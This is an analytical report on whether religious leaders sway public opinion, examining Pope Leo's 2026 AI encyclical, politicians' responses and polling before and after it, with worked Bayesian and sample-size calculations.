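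The skeptic from the earlier example shows why the process might matter. She thought there was a 20% chance that global warming was a serious threat and a 30% chance that the pope was a reliable judge of it, and his warning raised her estimate of the threat to 32%. Suppose that she first learns how carefully he studied and prayed about the question, and now thinks there is a 60% chance that he is reliable. After the same warning, her estimate of the threat rises to

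(0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 50%

A leader can achieve something similar by speaking against his expected interest. Go back to a 30% chance that he is reliable, but suppose he belongs to the skeptic's own side. An unreliable leader on that side would rarely warn about warming, because his followers would dislike it. If the chance of a warning from him is 10% instead of 50%, the skeptic's estimate of the threat becomes

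(0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 57%

Her estimate of the chance that he is reliable also rises, from 30% to 46%, whereas in the original example it fell to 15%. So a surprising messenger can gain credibility even with people who doubt the message. Francis may have lost this advantage among conservatives who already thought he sympathized with the left.

An expert from the audience's own faith might combine both advantages. Students at three evangelical colleges in the United States and Canada watched a recorded lecture by an evangelical climate scientist. *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change*, by Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb, reports gains on almost every question immediately afterward. But after the lecture, the students could easily guess which answers the researchers wanted.

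### Conditions that favor an effect

Religious cues seem to work best when the speaker shares an identity with the audience, asks for something specific and easy, faces only weak opposing messages, and takes a position that people wouldn't expect given the speaker's interests. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others, partly because researchers have deliberately varied only some of them.

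Shared identity has the most experimental support. Chu's team changed only what people knew about the faith of Collins and his colleagues, and Margolis changed only the religious language in an ad. Both changes helped, at least among committed believers. But the effect on people's intentions was small in the vaccine study, and the evangelical label had no clear additional effect in the refugee experiment. Buckley's experiment with Francis's name suggests that sharing a speaker's religion isn't enough to persuade people who disapprove of him.

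The evidence that religious cues work better when they ask for a specific, easy action comes mostly from comparing different studies. A couple in Brazil could act on the pope's words that night, in private and at no immediate cost. Francis did not sway Italians whom researchers asked to give €20 to a campaign for a meat tax. But these requests differed in many other ways. Getting a free vaccine is also specific and fairly easy, yet Collins's faith barely changed people's intentions. Nobody seems to have tested the same religious leader making both an easy request and a hard one.

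Weak counter-cues are also a plausible condition for religious cues to work. Contraception was not a fight between two national parties in Brazil, and no politician seems to have answered John Paul II as Bush and Santorum answered Francis. Republican leaders were divided on immigration in 2013. The Senate passed the reform bill by 68 votes to 32, and John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, also supported reform, so evangelicals who agreed with their pastors could find prominent Republicans on the same side. The condition is not absolute, since evangelicals moved toward support even as other Republicans became more opposed.

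The idea that leaders persuade more when they speak against their expected interest has the strongest logic behind it, but perhaps the least evidence. Evangelical leaders moved opinion while contradicting their followers' party, and Republican politicians persuaded Republicans to consider a vaccine that many of them distrusted. In both cases the speakers also shared an identity with the audience, so we can't tell how much the unexpected message added. Separating the two effects would require an experiment in which equally familiar leaders of the same faith give the same message, and the audience expects it from only one of them.

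## What have religious and moral leaders said about AI, and how did politicians respond?

John Paul II's message about contraception was fairly easy to understand and act on, but it's less clear what religious leaders want people to believe or do about AI. People can follow leaders only on what they have said, and most of these leaders' texts on AI are about dignity, work, war and concentrated power. Few discuss AI catastrophe, meaning very large-scale harm from AI, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

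### The Vatican's 2025 note

On January 28, 2025, sixteen months before Pope Leo's encyclical, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI, with Pope Francis's approval. Much of it deals with harms that AI was already causing or could cause without becoming much more capable. The departments warned that AI was eliminating jobs, and insisted that human lives are "intrinsically valuable, independent of their economic output." They also objected to surveillance that benefits a few people at the expense of many. Francis had said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," and the departments repeated his call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and strike targets without direct human involvement.

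In paragraph 101, the departments wrote that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" that could threaten entire regions or humanity itself, and that this danger "demands serious attention."

This statement about extinction is clearer than one might expect from the Vatican, but it is narrow because it rests on an argument about weapons. The departments reasoned that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. Many AI safety researchers worry instead that a very capable system with the wrong goals could escape human control even if nobody had built it as a weapon. The departments also didn't say how likely extinction was, and in the next paragraph they called misuse by people with malicious intentions "the more immediate and pressing concern."

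The note also mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could think at least as well as people do, in a discussion of religion. There, the departments worried mainly that people would turn to AI for meaning and make it a substitute for God. A Catholic who read the whole note could reasonably conclude that extinction deserves some attention but is not the Church's main concern about AI.

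### What Leo wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo's encyclical of May 25, 2026, carries more authority than the note, but it is about 42,300 words long, so most people will know it only from a few phrases.

Human dignity is the main theme. The Weirton Daily Times' *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* quotes Leo as writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed." He seems to have been talking about what makes people valuable, not which machines are possible, because he went on to describe the essence of humanity as "the capacity for relationship and love." Read alone, though, the line could pass for a warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

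He also defended the value of human work and warned that data and AI could together produce a kind of digital slavery. He wrote that it was "not permissible" to entrust lethal, irreversible decisions in war to AI. He did not want the technology to remain "in the hands of a few" (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*).

According to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, Leo wrote that invoking ethics in the abstract was not enough and called for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He was asking for legislation, which most citizens can support only indirectly.

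The encyclical does not discuss AGI or superintelligence. Leo allowed that AI systems may "often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity," as quoted in The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions*, but he argued that they lack the emotional and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He came closest to discussing loss of control when he warned that some weapons are now beyond human control, though this warning concerned particular weapons, not AI systems in general.

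People who worry about AI catastrophe noticed that the encyclical leaves it out. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström welcomed the pope as a possible ally against large technology companies but criticized "the absence of any discussion at all of the existential risk" from a misaligned superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* compared the encyclical unfavorably with the 2025 note, which had at least discussed AGI and catastrophic risk. The comparison is fair, though the note had only a few sentences on extinction. Some admirers read the encyclical similarly. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats it as a text about concentrated power and not about a "sentient supercomputer."

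At the encyclical's launch, Pope Leo explained his call to "disarm" AI by saying it must be freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death." Anthony Granado of the US bishops' conference took disarming AI to mean slowing it down, and the Weirton Daily Times compared it to nuclear disarmament. People who heard only that the pope wants to disarm AI might well assume he thinks it could kill everyone. If so, the encyclical could raise concern about catastrophe even though it contains no argument about it. To test this, a pollster would have to ask people what they think the pope said.

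### Superintelligence and other religious statements

The best-known public statement on superintelligence came from a secular organization, the Future of Life Institute, in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The introduction listed human extinction and loss of control among the possible harms.

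The signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. He has also written in Transformer that superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight." But his signature is a much weaker cue than a pope's, because few Catholics will have heard of him and he did not sign on behalf of the Church.

The table compares the three texts.

| Subject | *Antiqua et nova*, January 2025 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 |
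|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Human worth does not depend on economic output | Lists loss of dignity as a possible harm | The main theme |
| Work | AI should assist people, not replace them | Lists economic obsolescence as a possible harm | Defends the value of human work |
| War | Prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons | Lists national security risks | AI must not make lethal decisions |
| Concentrated power | AI could enrich a few and impoverish many | Lists loss of freedom and disempowerment | Technology should not be in the hands of a few |
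| Extinction or loss of control | Deserves serious attention, but misuse is more pressing | The main reason for a prohibition | Some weapons are beyond human control; nothing on superintelligence |

Two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, had raised the problem of control earlier, in a May 2025 letter to President Trump, whom both had advised. They supported American leadership in AI and did not call for a halt, but they warned against building machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. Their letter may be a better test of religious influence on this subject than anything from the Vatican, because they are conservatives whom Republicans would not expect to criticize the technology industry. But they addressed it to the president rather than to churchgoers, and it got far less attention than the encyclical.

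Other religious leaders have mostly focused on ethics, dignity and fair treatment, and have said very little about whether AI might escape human control. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023, and Buddhist and other Asian religious leaders joined in 2024. The Call commits its signatories to principles such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, has pressed for tests of whether AI systems portray religions accurately and respectfully.

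### The quarrel over Iran

Many Americans already had a view of Leo's politics when the encyclical came out. In April 2026 he and Trump had quarreled publicly over the war in Iran, and Vice President JD Vance, who is Catholic, had sided with Trump. Leo's position was partly theological, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) notes his recent statements that God does not justify war. The Daily Beast reports that Leo and Trump had clashed several times during Trump's second term.

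The encyclical touched on the same subject, with Leo writing that just war theory, the Catholic tradition on when war can be morally justified, was outdated and had "all too often been used to justify any kind of war." PBS expected his stance on lethal AI to become "another flash point" with the administration. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke at the launch, warned against reading the encyclical as another episode in the drama between Trump and Leo. She was probably right about Leo's intentions, since he signed the text on May 15 and a document of that length takes a long time to write, but listeners had heard about the quarrel before they heard about the encyclical.

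The skeptic from the earlier example shows how much this could matter. A warning from a pope whom she gave a 30% chance of being reliable raised her estimate of a threat from 20% to 32%. Suppose that the threat is AI, and that the argument over Iran has already halved her trust in him, to 15%. The same warning now raises her estimate only to

(0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.50) ≈ 25%

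That is a rise of about 5 points instead of 12. The only thing that has changed is her opinion of the pope.

The quarrel would do this much damage only if she let a disagreement about war affect her opinion of Leo's judgment on AI. Conservatives in 2015 mostly seem to have limited their doubts about Francis to the climate, and Republicans might limit their doubts about Leo to Iran. The quarrel could also lead people who opposed the war to trust Leo more. In that case, it would widen the partisan gap in responses to the encyclical, even if the average response stayed the same.

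### Anthropic at the launch

Leo presented the encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Hedges (2026) calls the presence of someone neither Catholic nor from the Vatican "very unusual." Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) also mentioned Anthropic's presence in the headline of their news report on the launch, "Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death ..."

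Olah builds the technology, so his presence could have helped make up for the technical expertise Leo had said he lacked. Olah also spoke against his company's apparent interest when he said that AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing." Wagman (2026) quotes this approvingly in an opinion piece and argues that when Silicon Valley and the Church agree, governments should ask what they know.

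Others were more suspicious. Simple News Channel's *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026) describes how parts of Silicon Valley criticized the Vatican, Anthropic and the alliance between them. Marko Jukic, an analyst at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, accused the pope of "aping" the ideas of the effective altruists behind Anthropic, who belong to a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The complaint is odd, because Leo left out AI catastrophe, the effective altruists' best-known concern.

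The more plausible worry is political. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Trump administration at the time, after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of AI. Republicans who knew this may have seen two of Trump's opponents on the same stage. Anthropic also stood to gain from the Vatican's approval, so Olah's remarks were not entirely against its interest. Nobody seems to have tested whether mentioning Anthropic makes people more or less receptive to what Leo said.

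### How politicians responded

Republicans' responses varied. Doug Burgum, the Republican interior secretary, dismissed the encyclical in a Fox News interview the next morning. Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for ‘Editorializing’ About AI* reports that the host, Maria Bartiromo, had brought it up. Burgum said he "didn't know that tech editorializing was part of the role of being pope." Jeb Bush and Rick Santorum said similar things about Pope Francis in 2015.

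David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, made a more substantial argument. He praised Leo's attention to human dignity but asked what would stop governments with sweeping power over AI from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). He called this "the real alignment problem," borrowing researchers' term for the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend.

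Burgum questioned whether the pope should be talking about AI, and Sacks questioned the remedy, but neither man denied in his quoted remarks that AI is dangerous. Sacks also gave people another reason to fear AI, namely what governments might do with it. In 2015, by contrast, critics such as Santorum and Peggy Noonan attacked the science behind the pope's message. If counter-cues mainly affect the opinions they address, Burgum's and Sacks's replies should have reduced support for regulation more than concern about AI.

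Vance was much friendlier. He said he had read only bits and pieces of the encyclical but that it sounded "very profound" and was the sort of thing one would hope for from a Church leader. *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, an article in the newsletter Letters from Leo, which is sympathetic to the pope, reports that Vance quoted the encyclical to Air Force cadets a few days later. Vance had opposed Leo over Iran a month earlier, so his praise may have carried more weight with Republicans than a Democrat's would have. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, also supported the encyclical.

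Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative whose California district includes the headquarters of several technology companies, made the most use of the encyclical. In August, he and a bipartisan group of colleagues went to the Vatican, where he praised it to the pope in person (Capitol Releases, *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI*, 2026). He then wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to ask how they would protect jobs, dignity and equality and follow the encyclical's principles (IANS, 2026). Other officials also responded, including Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat (Scanlon, *Washington Roundup*).

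Commentators did more than these politicians to associate Leo with the left. The Fox News opinion piece opened by calling him a "powerful new ally" in Bernie Sanders's "war against AI." Praise from the left could have had a similar effect. WTTW News' *‘Love My Woke Pope’* (2026) takes its title from an Instagram caption that continued "(I'm not even Catholic)," posted by an account with more than 3 million followers. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans react against their opponents' endorsements, that caption may have hurt Leo among Republicans as much as Burgum did. But not all conservative media treated him as an opponent. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* urged Catholics, including Trump's supporters, to read the encyclical and use it in legislation, while admitting that Leo and the administration disagreed about military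 AI and deregulation.

So a Catholic Republican following the news in late May could have heard that the encyclical was profound, that its subject was none of the pope's business, or that it helped Bernie Sanders. These cues seem more mixed than those the same person would have heard in June 2015.

### Reception in Congress and among the bishops

Catholic organizations quickly took the encyclical to Congress. *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak, 2026) reports that the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about it on June 2. On June 17, three theologians discussed it at a briefing in the Capitol, according to Boston College's *Daniel Daly*. In Minnesota, legislative staff asked the state Catholic conference's chaplain to lead a study group on the text.

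Granado, who meets regularly with politicians on the bishops' behalf, told the National Catholic Register that "a lot of people are listening." He is well placed to know, but he is a lobbyist describing the success of his own cause, and politicians have little reason to tell him that they disagree with the pope.

The bills he and his colleagues discussed were mostly about children and work. The bishops' conference calls the Kids Online Safety Act a "good start." It would require platforms to add protections for minors and would cover some chatbots and recommendation algorithms. The bill had 76 co-sponsors from both parties but had been stuck in the Senate since 2025, so a lack of moral support was probably not the obstacle. Another bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would make employers report jobs lost to AI. Both bills are older than the encyclical. In Minnesota,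 a bill to ban minors from using chatbots recreationally failed despite the bishops' support.

These are reasonable ways to apply Leo's teaching, and they are more specific than the phrases that made the news. But they also narrow the message further. Someone who learns of the encyclical from Khanna's letters or a debate about chatbots will hear about jobs and children, but probably not about losing control of AI.

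The strongest claim of political influence concerns Trump. Letters from Leo points out that within days of the encyclical's release, he signed an executive order on AI that he had previously shelved. The order asks companies to give the federal government access to models that could be a security risk, and Granado saw it as a possible turning point. But the timing is the only evidence that the pope influenced the order. Granado also described an internal White House debate that could have produced it without the pope. The order also doesn't closely match the encyclical, which focuses more on dignity and work than on the security risks of particular models.

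American bishops, or at least their leaders, responded faster to AI than they did to climate change. The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026) reports that Archbishop Paul Coakley, the president of the bishops' conference, praised the encyclical for reminding people that technology cannot replace "a child of God." It also reports that the conference's doctrine committee would coordinate the conference's work on AI. After *Laudato Si'*, most bishops never mentioned climate change in their columns. AI may be easier for them to talk about because it hasn't yet divided their parishioners by party as climate change has. But a statement by the conference's president reaches few parishioners, and researchers would need to count columns and sermons to learn whether other bishops and priests are repeating the message.

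Leo also gained some secular support. Bill Gates wrote that the encyclical "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done," according to the National Catholic Reporter. Gates was thinking about how to preserve our humanity "in a time when machines can out-think us," a possibility he stated more plainly than Leo had.

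## Did opinion on AI move after the 2026 encyclical?

Politicians who quoted Pope Leo on AI in June were mostly repeating what voters already believed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that ended on March 20, two months before *Magnifica Humanitas*. Of those surveyed, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next ten years, and 42% expected a negative one.

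Americans had also been turning against AI for at least a year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April 2025 that 44% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). A further rise after May would therefore be weak evidence of the pope's influence. The same problem arises with *Laudato Si'*, because belief in global warming was already rising before it.

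Democrats and Republicans were closer on AI than on most subjects, but still divided. They were 24 points apart on whether the government has done too little, while Catholic Democrats and Catholic Republicans were 57 points apart in 2022 on whether climate change was a serious problem. The gap on AI was larger when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. It was 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Those answers probably reflect opinions of Harris and Trump more than opinions of AI, so the 24-point gap is a better guide.

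### Two polls three weeks apart

In its regular polls for *The Economist*, YouGov asked about the pace of AI before and after the encyclical. On May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. From May 29 to June 1, just after the encyclical came out, 65% thought so.

This looks like a fall, and it clearly isn't a rise. The 6-point drop is slightly more than chance would usually produce, since the margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 5 points. But the questions were different. In May, respondents had to choose between "too fast," "the right pace" and "too slowly," while in the later poll they could also answer "don't know," and 12% did.

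The last column of the table leaves out people who said they didn't know, which makes the polls more comparable. The table also includes an earlier poll from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which offered a "not sure" option.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Don't know or not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
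|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |

For the last poll, the calculation is 65 / (65 + 22 + 1) ≈ 74%. By this measure, the apparent fall becomes a 3-point rise, well within the margin of error. The adjustment is rough, because people with no opinion may tend to pick the middle answer if forced to choose, but it shows that the "don't know" option alone could explain the whole fall.

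Democrats and Republicans don't seem to have moved apart either. With the same adjustment, the share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast stayed at about 77%, and the share of Republicans who thought so rose from 68% to about 70%.

The second poll began four days after Leo presented the encyclical, too soon for sermons or months of news coverage to have had any effect. But if the effects of a message fade as quickly as they do in experiments, people who had heard the news should have been most affected in those first days.

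### The same people before and after

The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which recontacted its spring respondents between June 16 and July 19. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 1,241 of them, or 93%, answered again. That rate is unusually high; the panel used to study *Laudato Si'* in 2015 lost more than a quarter of its members.

The first two columns of figures below come from everyone in each wave. The last two cover only the people who answered both times.

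| View of AI | February–March | June–July | Change, same people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate it | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| Government has done too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | −0.6 | −3.1 to +1.9 |
| Its impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |

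The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) goes too far in describing views on regulation as "unchanged from the spring." The 3.4-point rise just misses statistical significance, so the true change could easily be zero or 6 points.

The third row is the closest to a measure of concern, and it fell slightly. These results make a rise of more than about 2 points unlikely. They also make a large effect from the encyclical unlikely, though a small one could have been offset by something else that made people more optimistic over the same four months. If the pope was as persuasive as a typical op-ed, we would expect a rise of about 1.5 points, which is too small for this survey to distinguish from no change.

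Opposition to data centers rose, and this was the only clear change. The pope probably had little to do with it. If he had made people more hostile to data centers by making them more worried about AI, their broader views of AI should have changed too. Local arguments over electricity bills and the environment are a more direct explanation. The rise does show that the panel could detect a large shift in opinion.

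There is no sign of a partisan backlash. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats, so the gap narrowed by about 2 points. The margin of error on the Republican change is about 8 points, so Republican opinion may not have changed. But a substantial fall, like the one people claimed to see among conservatives in 2015, is unlikely.

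The share of independents who wanted more regulation was 61% in both spring and summer, by the definition of "independent" used in the August report. The spring press release gave 72% because the center was then using a different definition, so the 11-point gap between the two publications does not show a fall in support.

Timing is a bigger problem than sample size. The second wave began 22 days after the encyclical's release. If a 5-point effect again halved every ten days, then by June 16 only

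5 × 0.5^2.2 ≈ 1.1 points

would have remained, and by July 19 almost nothing. The panel is therefore a fair test of whether the encyclical had a lasting effect on the public, but it could have missed a brief one.

The encyclical doesn't seem to have made AI a bigger subject for most people. The share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer. The center did not ask whether they had heard about AI from the pope.

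It also hasn't published results by religion. Those results might not help much, because only about a fifth of the panel, or roughly 240 people, would be Catholic, so the margin of error for the change among them would be about 8 points. The 2015 panel had the same problem.

### Polls from September and October

In later polls, the public was about as worried about AI as it was before the encyclical. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), almost the same as Pew's 63% in February. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, down two points from March.

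Quinnipiac's three readings are the most useful long series, because the pollster asked about the same thing each time:

| More harm than good in daily life | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| September 2026 | 53% |

The whole rise came before the encyclical. If the pope had strongly influenced opinion, the rise would probably have continued or sped up, but it stopped. He could still have kept the figure from falling, though the polls contain no evidence that he did.

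Other September polls can't be compared with anything earlier. Scanlon (2026) summarizes several of them in *Washington Letter*. In a CNN poll, 71% said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In a Politico poll, more Americans wanted to pause AI development than not, and a majority thought there was a real risk that it could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

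Even a clear rise in concern would have been hard to attribute to Leo, because other events came between the encyclical and Quinnipiac's interviews. These included warnings about rogue AI agents and new concerns raised by AI executives in September, which were more directly about catastrophe than the encyclical was.

Concern has not turned into a voting issue either. In a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote. The *Times* cautioned that the news changed quickly after interviews ended. But the result fits Lenz's finding that people can adopt a position without giving it much weight when they vote.

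There is even less evidence from other countries. Politico found similar views in Canada and Europe, but a single poll can't show a change. Nobody seems to have published surveys of Italy or Poland from before and after the encyclical. These would have been especially useful, since both countries have many Catholics and Leo's quarrel with Trump should matter less there.

### Agreeing with the pope without knowing it

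YouGov's poll from just after the encyclical also asked respondents whether they agreed with five statements about AI. Two came from the encyclical, two from the chief executives of Google and OpenAI, and one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. YouGov lightly edited the statements and did not tell respondents who had made them.

| Idea | Source | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
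|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feels no joy or pain and does not know what love or work mean | Leo | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| We can embrace AI so long as we keep our capacity for relationship and love | Leo | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| AI will open up ways of doing things that we cannot imagine | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% | 21% | 15% |
| AI will change jobs as earlier tools did, letting people do more | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% | 30% | 15% |
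| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | Yudkowsky | 22% | 50% | 28% |

People who like Leo and people who dislike him agreed with his two statements about AI at similar rates. YouGov took this to mean that his ideas about AI are less polarizing than other aspects of his papacy, which seems right for these two. It also suggests that many people who dislike him wouldn't object to this part of his message if they heard it from someone else.

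But the test doesn't show whether the pope changed anyone's mind. Respondents didn't know the statements were his, and many had probably held these views for years. To measure the pope's influence, YouGov could have put his name on the statements for a random half of the sample, as in Buckley's experiment with Francis. People who dislike Leo might then have agreed less.

Catholic news reports gave a different impression. Scanlon wrote that 61% of Americans "said they agreed with Pope Leo," in a story that the National Catholic Reporter also carried, though respondents had agreed with a sentence he wrote rather than with him. The story also linked the 83% figure to a longer passage from the encyclical, including parts respondents never saw, which say that AI systems have no body and do not mature through relationships.

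*Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses*, a news report published two days after the encyclical's launch, could be misread as evidence that the encyclical changed opinion. It quotes Jason Husser, director of the Elon University Poll, as saying that elements of the encyclical resonated with "many, but far from all, American adults." But his examples came from a survey of North Carolinians in April, a month before the encyclical was released. They show that Leo's views were already popular, which makes it harder to argue that he made them popular.

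Agreeing with either statement also isn't the same as being concerned. Leo's first statement is about what AI lacks, and Pichai's is a conditional endorsement of it. Someone can think both that a chatbot has no feelings and that it will do wonderful things. At least 48% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, since 83% and 65% add up to 148%.

The last row comes closest to measuring belief in AI catastrophe, but its statement is too extreme to support YouGov's conclusion that most Americans do not see AI as an existential threat. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone should disagree that it *will* kill everyone. Quinnipiac asked a much milder question in September, and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most of the difference probably comes from the wording, though the warnings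 about rogue agents may have contributed.

The 22% can't measure the encyclical's effect, because Leo did not discuss superintelligence and no earlier poll used the same statement.

### What happened to Leo's own ratings

Leo became less popular among Catholic Republicans in his first year. Smith (2026), in *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*, compares Pew surveys from August 2025 and from May 26 to June 1, 2026. In both surveys, Pew counted independents who lean toward a party as part of that party.

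| US Catholics' view of Leo | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable, all Catholics | 84% | 78% |
| Favorable, Republicans | 84% | 72% |
| Unfavorable, Republicans | 6% | 22% |
| Favorable, Democrats | 89% | 84% |
| Unfavorable, Democrats | 2% | 5% |

Chance could explain the 5-point fall among Democrats, but not the 12-point fall among Republicans. PRRI found a similar gap between the parties around the same time, with 79% of Catholic Democrats and 67% of Catholic Republicans viewing Leo favorably.

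Pew had no reading between August and late May, so this fall could have happened at any point in those nine months, and it would be wrong to blame the encyclical for it. During that period, Trump and the pope quarreled over Iran, and Trump called him "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy." In the later survey, 39% of Catholic Republicans said Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration. Interviewing for that survey started the day after Leo presented the encyclical, when many respondents would barely have heard of it.

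YouGov's unattributed statements point the same way. If people disliked Leo because of his views on AI, they should have been less likely to agree with those views when they read them without his name. They weren't. (The two statements were fairly mild, so this doesn't show how Republicans feel about his call for regulation.)

More than a fifth of Catholic Republicans now view Leo unfavorably, compared with one in 17 the summer before. Whatever caused this shift, it could affect how they respond to him on AI. In 2015, Catholics who disapproved of Francis's leadership reacted much worse to a climate message with his name on it, although an unfavorable opinion of a pope isn't the same as distrust of his judgment on a technology.

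Ratings like these can recover. In Pew's surveys, the share of all Catholics who viewed Francis favorably fell from 90% in February 2015 to 81% that October, then rose to 87% by January 2017. Leo also remains most popular with the Catholics most likely to hear about his encyclical in church. Among those who go to Mass at least weekly, 85% view him favorably, compared with 73% of those who seldom or never go.

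### How large a survey would have to be

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many people have heard of *Magnifica Humanitas*, although pollsters asked about awareness of *Laudato Si'* within a month of its release. There also doesn't appear to be a published experiment on the new encyclical, or a panel survey that reports results for Catholics.

Even a pollster who set out to measure the effect would struggle to do it with an ordinary sample. Suppose that the encyclical raised the share of weekly Mass-goers who think AI is advancing too quickly from 65% to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual .05 level, the number of weekly Mass-goers needed in each of two separate polls is roughly

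2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.05² ≈ 1,430

The 1.96 comes from the .05 significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the change. The product of 0.65 and 0.35 measures how much answers vary from person to person, and 0.05 is the size of the change.

National polls include far fewer than 1,430 weekly Mass-goers. About 19% of Pew's respondents were Catholic, and Kramarek's team found that 19% of Catholics go to Mass every week, so weekly Mass-goers are about 3.6% of adults. A poll would need nearly 40,000 respondents each time to include 1,430 of them. The table shows roughly the smallest shift among weekly Mass-goers that different surveys could detect if repeated.

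| Survey | Respondents | Weekly Mass-goers, estimated | Smallest shift it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 | 58 | 25 points |
| Pew's survey on Leo | 9,750 | 350 | 10 points |
| Pew's Religious Landscape Study | 36,908 | 1,330 | 5 points |

These figures are optimistic because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which makes the results less precise. In the Annenberg survey, weighting reduced precision as much as losing 40% of the respondents would have. With similar weighting, the required sample rises from 1,430 to about 2,400.

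Questioning the same people twice narrowed the margin of error for views on regulation in the Annenberg panel from about 4.7 points to 3.7. A panel as stable as that one would need about a third fewer people, or around 900 weekly Mass-goers before weighting.

A 5-point shift is itself a generous assumption. In 2023 only 52% of weekly Mass-goers had heard of *Laudato Si'*. If the same share heard about the new encyclical and it moved those people by 5 points, the shift among all weekly Mass-goers would be only 2.6 points. The required sample grows with the square of how much smaller the effect is, so the pollster would need

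1,430 × (5 / 2.6)² ≈ 5,300

weekly Mass-goers in each poll.

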